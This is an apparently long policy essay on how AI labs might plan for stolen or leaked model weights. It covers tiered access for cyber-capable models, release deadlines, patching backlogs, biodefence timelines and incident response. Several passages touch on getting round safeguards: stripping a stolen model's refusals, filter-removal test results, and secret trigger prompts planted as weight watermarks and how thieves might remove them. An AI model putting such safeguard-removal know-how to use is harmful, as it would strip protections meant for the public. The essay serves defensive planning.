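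By August, OpenAI had two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model, and Daybreak Red provides separately trained cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in an internal test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

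Removing the filters made almost no difference, so the model's trained refusals must have been blocking nearly all of these requests, and a thief can remove those cheaply. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one exploit test, but Sol did better on a harder one under the standard limits. Someone who stole the weights of Sol, the widely sold model, and stripped its refusals might therefore have most of what OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red.

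OpenAI's stages can also be very short. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave Daybreak organisations the model first, and paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Organisations can start scanning for flaws within a few days, but getting fixes installed takes far longer. The short lead mattered less because OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

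### Matching access to the danger

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out a general scheme called differential access. It aims to shape who can use a model's hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. The scheme offers three approaches, which a developer can mix.

| Approach | When it applies | Who gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The skills are low-risk, or open-weight models already have them | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
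| Manage access | The skills are risky, but many defenders could use them safely | Tiers of users, with more freedom for those who are secure and whom many others depend on |
| Deny by default | The skills would give a small criminal group the power of a state, or defeat ordinary defences | A few thoroughly checked defenders, or in the extreme only the developer and governments |

To choose between them, a developer scores the model's hacking skill on a scale from none to that of a well-resourced state, using its best score in any area. It then assesses the defenders. A company that makes an operating system can probably use a dangerous model well and keep its login secure, but a small water utility may be unable to do either. Even under the strictest approach, the scheme favours giving some defenders access, because otherwise nobody will be prepared when a state builds or steals a similar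 model.

Glasswing closely resembles one of the scheme's proposals, as two of the scheme's originators, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), point out in *Beyond Glasswing*. They recall suggesting a "rapid response force" of companies at the centre of the software supply chain, and several of the companies they gave as examples became Glasswing launch partners. Anthropic's current tiers and Trusted Access for Cyber are both forms of managed access.

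The scheme lets a developer treat a model as less capable once it has added safeguards. A lab planning for a leak should instead score each model twice, with and without safeguards. It can use the first score to decide who may use the model, but it should use the second to decide where the weights may be stored.

### Setting end dates

Restricting access only helps while attackers lack the capability, so the lab needs to set a deadline for each stage in advance. It can work backwards from when it expects an open-weight model to match its own. The invented schedule below is for a lab that expects a match in month 8, counting from the end of training.

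| Stage | New users | Kind of access | Ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of operating systems, browsers and major open-source software | Direct use of a hosted model | Month 2 |
| 2 | Security companies; power, water and hospital operators | Direct use for security companies, finished products for most operators | Month 4 |
| 3 | Any defender who passes an identity check | Hosted, with filters set by tier | Month 6 |
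| 4 | Everyone | Hosted, with full filters | No end date |

Every verified defender then has at least four months before the match. That is a modest margin, since WannaCry infected many unpatched computers two months after Microsoft released its fix. If the weights have a 5% chance of leaking each year, the chance that they leak before stage 3 ends is only about 2.5%. Most of the deadlines therefore depend on when the match is expected, and the risk of a leak is mainly a reason to be ready to move early.

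If the weights appear online in month 3, the lab should open stage 3 at once, because the restriction would then only keep the model from people who won't use a leaked copy. The lab should do the same if an open-weight model matches its own sooner than expected. A suspected theft by a government is harder to respond to, since criminals still don't have the model. The lab could then give access to more vetted defenders, starting with the likely targets, without opening it to everyone.

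Anthropic would probably have opened direct access to Mythos sooner if it had set a deadline. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could do the same kind of work, though less reliably. Anthropic opened applications for direct Mythos access on 6 October, about a week after its researchers wrote that similarly capable models had arrived. In the meantime, defenders outside Glasswing could use OpenAI's models and, from August, Anthropic's scanning tool.

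Stage 1 should begin as soon as the model is usable, because a thief can take the weights from then on. The lab can check its first partners beforehand. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that the new hacking skills shouldn't have surprised anyone. He told Congress that researchers in early 2025 forecast a score of 87% on a programming test within a year, and that the leading models scored around 80% a year later. Such forecasts can miss a jump, since Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be well ahead of the trend in cyber skills, but they are still good enough for a lab to know that it should start vetting. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access already take longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

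### Choosing the first users

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways for a lab to choose whom to help first. It can start with companies that already protect many customers, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for others, or with services where a successful attack would do the most harm, such as electricity and water.

If a leak could come at any time, it is better to give access first to the organizations that can protect the most people. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who runs the system can install the fix, whereas a hospital that finds the same flaw has to report it and wait. OpenAI gives a similar reason for working with security vendors, which can block an attack on their customers' networks before the permanent fix is ready.

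Once fixes exist, the consequences of an attack become the better guide to who should get priority, because hospitals and utilities are often the slowest to install fixes. These operators may also need something other than the model, since a water company with no security staff gets little from a login to a frontier model. Ee and Kraprayoon propose giving them finished tools, tested on simulated versions of real control systems, and sending engineers to work with them for a while.

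### Hosted use or a copy of the weights

Some partners have good reasons to want their own copy of the weights. They may work on networks with no internet connection, or they may not want to show another company the flaws in their products. After the suspension in June, they may also worry about losing the service when they need it most.

Each outside copy adds a place from which the weights can leak, however. Suppose the developer has a 5% yearly chance of a leak and gives copies to ten partners, each with a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

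1 − 0.95 × 0.99^10 ≈ 14%

The ten partner copies nearly triple the yearly risk of a leak, even though each partner is only a fifth as likely as the developer to lose the weights. The chance of a leak within five years rises from about 23% to about 53%. The assumed yearly risk of 1% per partner may well be too low, since few partners have a security team like a frontier lab's. At 3% each, the chance of a leak within a year is 30%. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations had held copies at 1% each, a leak within the year would have been about 87% likely. Mistral's miqu leaked from a partner, through an employee of an early customer.

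Hosted access has its own weak points. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricting a powerful model makes it a valuable target, and that its security then depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. In April, a group used a contractor's credentials to get into Mythos Preview within a day. With 200 partners, a login will probably be stolen eventually, but the lab can cancel it and can limit what each login allows in the meantime.

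A developer that hosts its model also sees what users do with it. Anthropic keeps all Mythos traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Those records presumably include details of unfixed flaws, so the lab has to guard them nearly as carefully as the weights. Anthropic is preparing to let customers keep the records in storage they control, where automated monitoring would run on them. Customers would then have control of their records, which is one of the main reasons to want a copy of the model, and the weights would not have to move.

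Cloud companies that host the model are a separate case because their data centres need the weights in usable form. A lab could keep the early stages on its own sites and add cloud partners only when those sites can no longer serve all the users. If a partner can't work over the internet, the lab could lend it a locked machine with encrypted weights and take it back at the end of the stage. That copy should count as an eleventh site in the sum, with its own estimate of risk.

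### Narrow or broad access

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in public about how many people should get access to their cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic, which was admitting about 40 organisations in April, with OpenAI, which was trying to make its tools widely available for defence. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred objective criteria and automated identity checks, with stricter controls for riskier capabilities.

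Planning for a leak somewhat supports OpenAI's side. Admitting thousands of hosted users adds little to the chance of a leak unless the lab needs more data centres to serve them. Broad access does make misuse more likely, and a lab can't tell what a person intends from an identity check. Broad access also gives rivals more chances to distil the model, and Meserole warns that the copies they train don't inherit its safeguards. A wide release can therefore shorten the lead that the earlier stages relied on. Narrow access makes most sense for a short time after a large jump in capability, and the case for it weakens every month after that.

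The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any tiered access. It argues that attackers already have capable open-weight models, so restricting access mostly holds back the defenders who aren't given it. It cites AISLE's finding that small open models could spot several of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had found. But AISLE had those models examine only the relevant code, which is much easier than searching a whole system, and open-weight models were still far behind at building exploits in July. The restriction therefore probably did deny attackers some capability in the spring, though R Street's argument was much stronger by the autumn.

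R Street also claims that a bank has an advantage over an attacker with the same model, because only the bank can scan its private source code. This is true of software the bank wrote itself, but banks also run a great deal of software from other companies and depend on those suppliers to find and fix its flaws.

The charge that selection favours large firms is harder to answer. R Street notes that Glasswing's early members were mostly big, well-known companies and that OpenAI's first group for GPT-5.5-Cyber overlapped with them. Choosing by reach will always tend to produce such a list, because large firms make most of the software that everyone uses. The way members were chosen deserved more criticism. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic adopted published criteria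 in October, which are better than lobbying but still favour established firms. A small testing company without industry accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work to get Red Team Access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that developers can't see classified intelligence about threats, so they may overlook government systems that matter more than a famous company's.

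Many on both sides of this argument agree that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching the flaws its model found. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a lockdown during an epidemic, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. In their view, neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. The purpose of a restricted stage is to get patches out before attackers catch up, so tiered access and patching belong together. But if maintainers are already overwhelmed, admitting another hundred teams to look for flaws mostly lengthens the queue. When places are scarce, a lab should favour organisations that can write and ship a fix themselves over ones that can only report the problem.

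## Using the defensive head start

When a lab reaches a dangerous capability first, defenders get some time to prepare, but it helps only if they can finish before other models catch up. In hacking, open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, which can be just enough time to fix software, though many organisations will install the fixes too late. By November 2026, maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Most defences against biological weapons take longer than a year, so a few months' warning wouldn't make it safe for a dangerous biological model to leak.

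### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or build biological weapons, that some people would try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she thinks governments would fail if they tried to keep such models out of public hands indefinitely, as many people worried about these risks conclude they must. Her reason is that matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, even as training the world's best model gets more expensive, and the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed level. A government trying to keep that ability scarce would have to police smaller and smaller computers, eventually down to gaming chips in people's homes. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large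 enough plot of land came under suspicion.

Toner calls the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and she proposes using it to prepare. The newest models can help with some of this work, such as building better security tools. Much of it, such as stockpiling masks or planning how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack, needs no AI.

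Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, and she supports limited efforts such as the current practice of keeping the strongest models private for a while. The other is to see the danger coming sooner, through forecasts and tests of how much models help people make weapons. The second suits a lab that expects a leak, because the lab would still benefit from an early warning even if a leak ended the buffer sooner. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's February 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. By her reckoning, that buffer is now nearly two years old.

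She also says where the approach could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about society's ability to cope. Even one threat could be too much if the buffer is very short, if infrastructure operators can't change their practices in time, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't apply the argument to losing control of AI systems, because societies have long experience of people misusing new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

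### The case for keeping models scarce

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for the position Toner was answering. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to protect weights, and both to keep terrorists from misusing the models. They say a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

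They put biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in the second group. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a new pathogen, and the pathogen multiplies on its own. In infrastructure, the defender has to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Yet power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, because operators can't shut them down, depend on old software, or bought that software from a company that no longer exists.

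Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect labs to keep their weights from the most capable states, and think trying would cost too much. They worry more about weights becoming public, because terrorists could then get them and nobody could undo the release. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution and say it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports short delays for much the same reason. They still disagree about whether a ban on a particular level of virology skill could last once that level became cheap to reach. A lab can plan for a leak without settling this, since both arguments give it reason to guard its weights and neither justifies assuming that guarding them will work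 forever.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. They would put the effort into resilience instead. They note that automated tools have for years found flaws better than any human, and that these tools were free to everyone but mainly helped defenders. That history is less reassuring for schools, hospitals and power grids, which they agree are poorly defended. Governments have done little to build resilience, they explain, because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, whereas restricting a few AI companies can take a single order. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that anyone will use a head start just because it has provided one.

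### What counts as ready

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, ask how to reduce the harm from a capability after it has spread, and they mention leaks and theft among the reasons to ask. They sort the possible measures by the point at which each one interrupts an attack:

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by restricting materials or making prosecution more likely.
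- **Defence** stops the attempt from succeeding, as a patched computer does.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, for instance with backup power in hospitals and practised plans for restarting an electricity grid.

Remedies are especially useful when time is short. A hospital that can restore its records from offline backups can recover even if an attacker exploits a flaw nobody had found, so it doesn't depend on anyone finishing every patch in time.

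Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, then carrying them out and measuring whether they work. A lab can do much of the risk assessment itself, because it can test a model before outsiders know it exists, but other people have to do most of the work of carrying out the responses and measuring their results.

The head start ends when attackers first get the capability, from leaked weights or from a rival's equivalent model. If L is the date of a leak, M the date of the match and D the date by which defences are in place, preparation succeeds only if

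D < min(L, M)

A defense is "in place" only once it has been deployed, not when its design is finished. For example, the vulnerable computers must be running the patch, or people must have received the vaccine.

The lab can estimate when defences will be ready (D) and when a rival will match the model (M), but a leak could come at any time. Suppose defences will be ready in month 6 and a rival will match the model in month 7. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the chance of one before the defences are ready is only about 2.5%. If the defences won't be ready until month 9, they will come two months after the rival matches the model, however well the lab secures the weights.

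A secret theft by a government ends the head start only for that government's likely targets.

### What Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, is the largest public test of a defensive head start in cybersecurity. The figures published in Anthropic (2026) cover the company's own search of open-source software and exclude the flaws that partners found in their own products.

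| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The first delay is in checking candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of them, and Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". Anthropic also hasn't yet reported some confirmed flaws, because it and its partners lack the capacity.

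The second delay is with the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to them. On 22 May they had fixed 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures quoted on the security site Openwall (2026). But the number of reports without a fix has tripled since then, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

The security company VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion from the same programme, counting only 217 flaws as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted another 4,866 that had been sent to maintainers and 193 still waiting to be sent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

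According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, but only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's policy of waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing details, which VulnCheck described in June, may account for some of the gap. The larger figure is the better measure of what maintainers have done, and it rose much faster than the ledger count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put it at 421 in September, so maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in roughly two months.

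According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, misreads the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic had yet to report them. The worry about delay is still reasonable, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

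His strongest criticism concerns the burden on maintainers. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This doesn't fit well with the 94.2% of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real. But that rate doesn't cover unreviewed findings, and Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer doesn't think it worth fixing. Severity ratings were unreliable too. Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

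Many maintainers are volunteers. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the team handling security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to rest. The team published 34 flaw records in September, its highest monthly total, despite being closed for almost half the month. If maintainers keep fixing Anthropic's reports at the autumn's pace, the current backlog will last more than three years. Many of those reports will need no fix, but even half the backlog would take more than a year and a half.

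Glasswing seems to have gone better inside large companies. In its May update, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies own the code and pay people to repair it. The programme's total effect is probably better than the public record suggests, but it is hard to measure because outsiders can't check how many serious flaws the companies fixed.

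VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws first, which was the purpose of the programme, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

### From a released fix to an installed one

A released fix protects nobody until people install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, which organisations have most reason to patch quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

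Murphy and Stone argue that many companies have got away with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI hacking removes that protection. They also show that money and warnings aren't always enough. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax received a government alert about a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. It patched its systems within days but missed one old application because it had no complete list of where it used the software. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans.

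Estimates of how quickly attackers strike depend on which flaws one counts. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws the company tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication and 85% within a month. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws and reports a median gap of 272 days, with 47% taking more than a year.

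CrowdSec's figure is the better guide to new flaws because the government catalogue started only in November 2021. An older flaw can have a late date in the catalogue even if attackers had been using it for years. But Heaton's data show that old flaws stay useful to attackers because so many computers remain unpatched.

Publishing a fix can also increase the risk to people who don't install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. So while a programme that releases thousands of patches in a few months protects organisations that install them quickly, it puts slower ones at greater risk. The lab should help the slower ones at the same time, for example by working with their security vendors.

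Fixing fewer, better-chosen flaws also helps. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws. They recommend ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the systems are and how far the damage could spread. Fifty reports that come with tested patches may do more good than a thousand unranked ones.

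### A schedule for a hacking capability

Suppose a lab finishes a model on 4 January 2027 that can build advanced exploits, and expects an open-weight model to match it seven months later, on 4 August, which is the slow end of the range AISI measured. The lab spends four weeks finding, checking and reporting the worst flaws in widely used software. At the ordinary pace, maintainers take the full 90 days that Anthropic's policy allows before details become public, and organisations take the median 87 days to install the patches. At the faster pace, the lab supplies tested patches and pays engineers to help, so maintainers finish in 30 days.

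| Step | Ordinary pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lab starts looking for flaws | 4 January | 4 January |
| Maintainers receive checked reports | 1 February | 1 February |
| Maintainers release fixes | 2 May | 3 March |
| Half of organisations have installed them | 28 July | 29 May |
| Expected open-weight match | 4 August | 4 August |

At the ordinary pace, half the organisations are ready with a week to spare and the other half are late. If the match came after four months, in early May, hardly any of them would have installed anything. The faster pace gives the slower half 67 days to catch up.

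The faster pace also helps if the weights leak. If they appear online on 4 April, organisations will have had 32 days to install the fixes. At the ordinary pace, maintainers won't have released the fixes yet, and defenders will have to improvise.

Some systems won't meet any of these deadlines. A hospital scanner may run software that its maker no longer updates, and a water plant may be able to stop for maintenance only once a year. By about 1 June, the operators should have tested their offline backups and have a second plan, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet, switching off the vulnerable feature or filtering the traffic that reaches it. The lab can help by giving them a short list of the systems most at risk.

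If the lab can see in May that most critical operators will still be exposed in August, it should delay wide release or keep the strongest hacking skills restricted. This won't delay a rival from matching the model's capabilities, but it avoids adding customer misuse and new hosting sites in the weeks when defenders are weakest.

### Why biological defences take longer

Software defenders can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but biological defences take longer because they need factories, laboratories, laws and trained people. Toner lists four that governments could build up during a buffer: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease, and developing vaccines and treatments. Recent experience gives a rough idea of how long each takes.

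Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, can screen orders by checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. Many of the largest companies have done this voluntarily since 2009, so improving their software could take only months. Getting every seller to screen takes much longer. In October 2023 President Biden ordered screening rules that would apply only to buyers with federal funding. They were due to take effect 18 months later, in April 2025, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

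Protective equipment is quicker to produce if factories have spare capacity. In early 2020, 3M doubled its worldwide output of N95 respirators to nearly 100 million a month within about two months, but it expected a further doubling to take another year. A government that orders respirators before an outbreak avoids competing with other buyers. The respirators also work against almost any airborne disease, including new ones.

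Expanding disease monitoring across a country takes years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national wastewater programme in September 2020 and had just over 400 sites by February 2022. Those sites tested for a known virus. Detecting an unfamiliar pathogen means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and needs more expertise.

Vaccines are the slowest defence. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, and the United States opened vaccination to all adults in April 2021. This was extraordinarily fast, helped by huge government spending, years of earlier research on related viruses, and enough infections to show quickly whether the vaccines worked. Without an outbreak, a trial has far fewer infections from which to measure a vaccine's effect, and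 developers might not know what to target in an engineered virus until someone releases it. Governments have since backed a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but people would still have to wait for manufacturing and delivery.

This record supports Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, that biological defences generally lag behind attacks. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Screening and controls on dangerous materials work at those steps, whatever model the attacker used.

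### A schedule for a biological capability

Now suppose that on 4 January 2027 the lab finds that its new model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known dangerous virus. The lab expects an open-weight model to match this ability a year later, on 4 January 2028, which gives defenders a longer head start than in the cyber case. It tells the government on the day of the finding, and work on every defence begins immediately. The completion dates are estimates based on the record above.

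| Defence | Ready by | Before the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Better screening at companies that already screen orders | April 2027 | Yes |
| Respirators for hospital staff | October 2027 | Yes, if the government orders immediately |
| Wastewater sequencing in most large cities | July 2028 | No |
| A legal duty to screen, covering every seller | January 2029 | No |
| A new vaccine, tested and stockpiled | 2030 or later | No |

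Two of the five defences are ready in time. If the match came after seven months, only the first, screening at the companies that already cooperate, would be ready. It is also the easiest to avoid, because an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't screen. Respirators protect hospital staff, but everyone else still needs a vaccine or some other way to avoid infection.

An earlier start changes the result more than faster work does. If tests on the previous model had given a clear warning in January 2026 and work had begun then, wastewater sequencing would be ready in July 2027 and the legal duty would be in place in January 2028, just as the match arrived. Such warnings will sometimes be wrong, but respirators and disease monitoring are also useful against natural outbreaks, so a false alarm wouldn't waste all the money.

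### When the defence can't be ready

If a defence won't be ready in time, the lab should say so openly and change its plans for the model. Giving vetted biologists early access may help them design a vaccine, but it can't reduce several years of work to one. The lab therefore shouldn't count a staged release as protection against a leak of this model.

The lab's first option is to retrain the model without the dangerous material, sell that version, and delete the original or archive it offline. The legal duty to screen takes two years to come into force. Archiving the original during that time, instead of keeping it in service, might cut the chance of a leak from about 10% to about 1%.

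Archiving doesn't affect the rival that is due to match the model in January 2028. The lab can't stop that release, but it can share its test results with governments and other developers, including those that publish weights, without describing how to make the virus. Those developers could then test for the same skill and filter their training data. This is the only option here that might delay the match, but it depends on competitors agreeing to make their models a little worse, and some may refuse.

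The lab should assume that at least one will, and fund whatever can be ready by the earlier date. In this example, that means paying for better screening software and offering it free to small DNA sellers. It also means pressing the government to order respirators in January, since an order placed in June would probably arrive after the match. Work on the vaccine should start at the same time, even though it will finish late, because people will still need it in 2030.

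## Preparing the response to a leak

Defenders lose their head start when the weights leak, but they may not know it unless the lab tells them. The lab can't get the copy back, but its actions in the first few days still affect how many people get the weights and how soon likely victims start protecting themselves. It should decide most of those actions in advance, because the people on duty will have incomplete facts and strong reasons to wait. The law requires few of these actions. California and New York require a developer to report a weight theft only if it results in death or injury.

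### The order of the response

The lab first has to confirm which model and version leaked, whether the file is complete, and, if it was encrypted, whether the key leaked too. The version matters because some internal test versions are more dangerous than the product, and some products share their weights with a restricted model. The investigation also needs a time limit because it may never find the answer, as when the CIA never worked out how much Schulte took. If the lab still can't confirm or rule out a suspected leak after, say, 24 hours, it should assume that everything it suspects was taken is gone.

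The lab has to stop further loss before it has that answer. It cuts outgoing connections from the systems that hold weights, cancels credentials, and copies the logs before anyone wipes a machine. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone temporarily to learn more, but a lab shouldn't do that while weights are leaving its systems.

A shutdown is expensive, but labs have shown they can bear one. After its incidents in July 2026, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models as well as some training. In a security drive that spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to product work. A leak plan needs similar criteria for restarting systems, or the timing will depend on commercial pressure.

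The lab then tells the government and other developers. If a state may be responsible, intelligence agencies might recognise the intruder's methods. Other developers may use the same cloud company or have the same flaw, so they need the technical details within hours. Meserole told Congress that many developers already have voluntary channels to CAISI, the American testing centre, and that his forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have an agreement for sharing threats and vulnerabilities. A lab needs separate contacts for xAI and other developers outside the forum. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share. A lab's lawyers can approve a standard message beforehand so that legal review doesn't delay the warning.

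The next step is to warn defenders. The best precedent is the NSA's early warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue, but the NSA could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix. A lab can only describe what its model is good at, so it should warn the companies that can protect the most people and give them the model to search their own code for flaws.

Finally, the lab decides what to tell the public. Its first statement will probably be partly wrong, so the lab should say which facts are still uncertain. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is risky for the lab to report "no evidence of misuse" if nobody has looked for any.

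### Public leaks and silent thefts

If the file is online, keeping the leak secret has little benefit. The lab should confirm the leak, immediately give verified defenders access to its model, and send takedown requests. It should also give hosts the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents, so that they can recognise exact copies. It shouldn't publish the hash, because that would help downloaders tell the real file from fakes.

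If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, there are no public copies to take down. Announcing the theft early would reveal to the thief which of its methods the lab has discovered, and would do little to help people the thief isn't targeting. The lab should tell the government and warn the likely targets privately, then announce the theft once investigators have closed the route the thief used. The plan should set a deadline for the announcement, perhaps 30 days, because a company can keep finding reasons to delay an embarrassing disclosure.

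At first the lab often won't know what kind of theft has occurred. A criminal may spend weeks looking for a buyer before posting anything, and a copy stolen by a state can leak again. The plan should therefore start with private warnings and have a public response ready to launch within an hour.

### Identifying a stolen model

A developer can mark its weights before a theft, for example by training the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt that nobody would type by chance. Jiashu Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had marked 11 language models this way without affecting normal behaviour, and that the mark survived some kinds of further training.

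Suppose a lab plants ten such prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected reply to each. If the chances are independent, the probability of five or more matches is about

252 × 0.001^5 ≈ 2.5 × 10^−13

or one in four trillion. So the lab could still identify a copy after retraining had erased half the marks. A thief who knows about the method can try to train the marks out or block odd prompts, however.

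Unplanned quirks can also identify a model. In 2024, students released a model called Llama3-V that closely matched one from the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama3-V could read ancient characters from bamboo slips, which ModelBest had trained its model to recognise using unpublished scans, and it made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. The students apologised and withdrew it. Comparing weights can be inconclusive. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied the copying, and nobody has settled the matter publicly.

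A lab could also give each storage site a slightly different copy of the weights, which would show where a leaked file came from. Compression might erase very small differences, so the lab should first test whether the differences survive it.

All of these methods require access to the suspect model. They work if someone posts the file or sells access to it, but not if a spy agency uses its copy in private. They also only identify a copy and can't recover it, as with Mistral's watermark in the leaked miqu model.

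### Hosts, computing providers and courts

Takedowns failed to contain the earlier leaks, but a lab may have a short time to stop the leak of a very large file. A torrent cannot survive without its source until the leaker has uploaded at least one complete copy, which takes about 44 hours for two terabytes at 100 megabits per second. If the lab persuades the leaker's hosting company to disconnect the server before then, nobody else has the whole file. This fails if the leaker has a faster connection, has compressed the model or has already given it to friends. Llama 3.1 405B spread within a day despite its size.

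Cloud providers can refuse to run the model for a thief who has to rent chips, but this doesn't stop a state or a large rival with its own chips. Providers also usually can't see what a customer runs on a rented server, and a thief can evade a check of the file's hash by changing a single number in the file. Providers can more easily act against someone who sells access to the model, because the lab can try its secret prompts on the service and send the provider the results.

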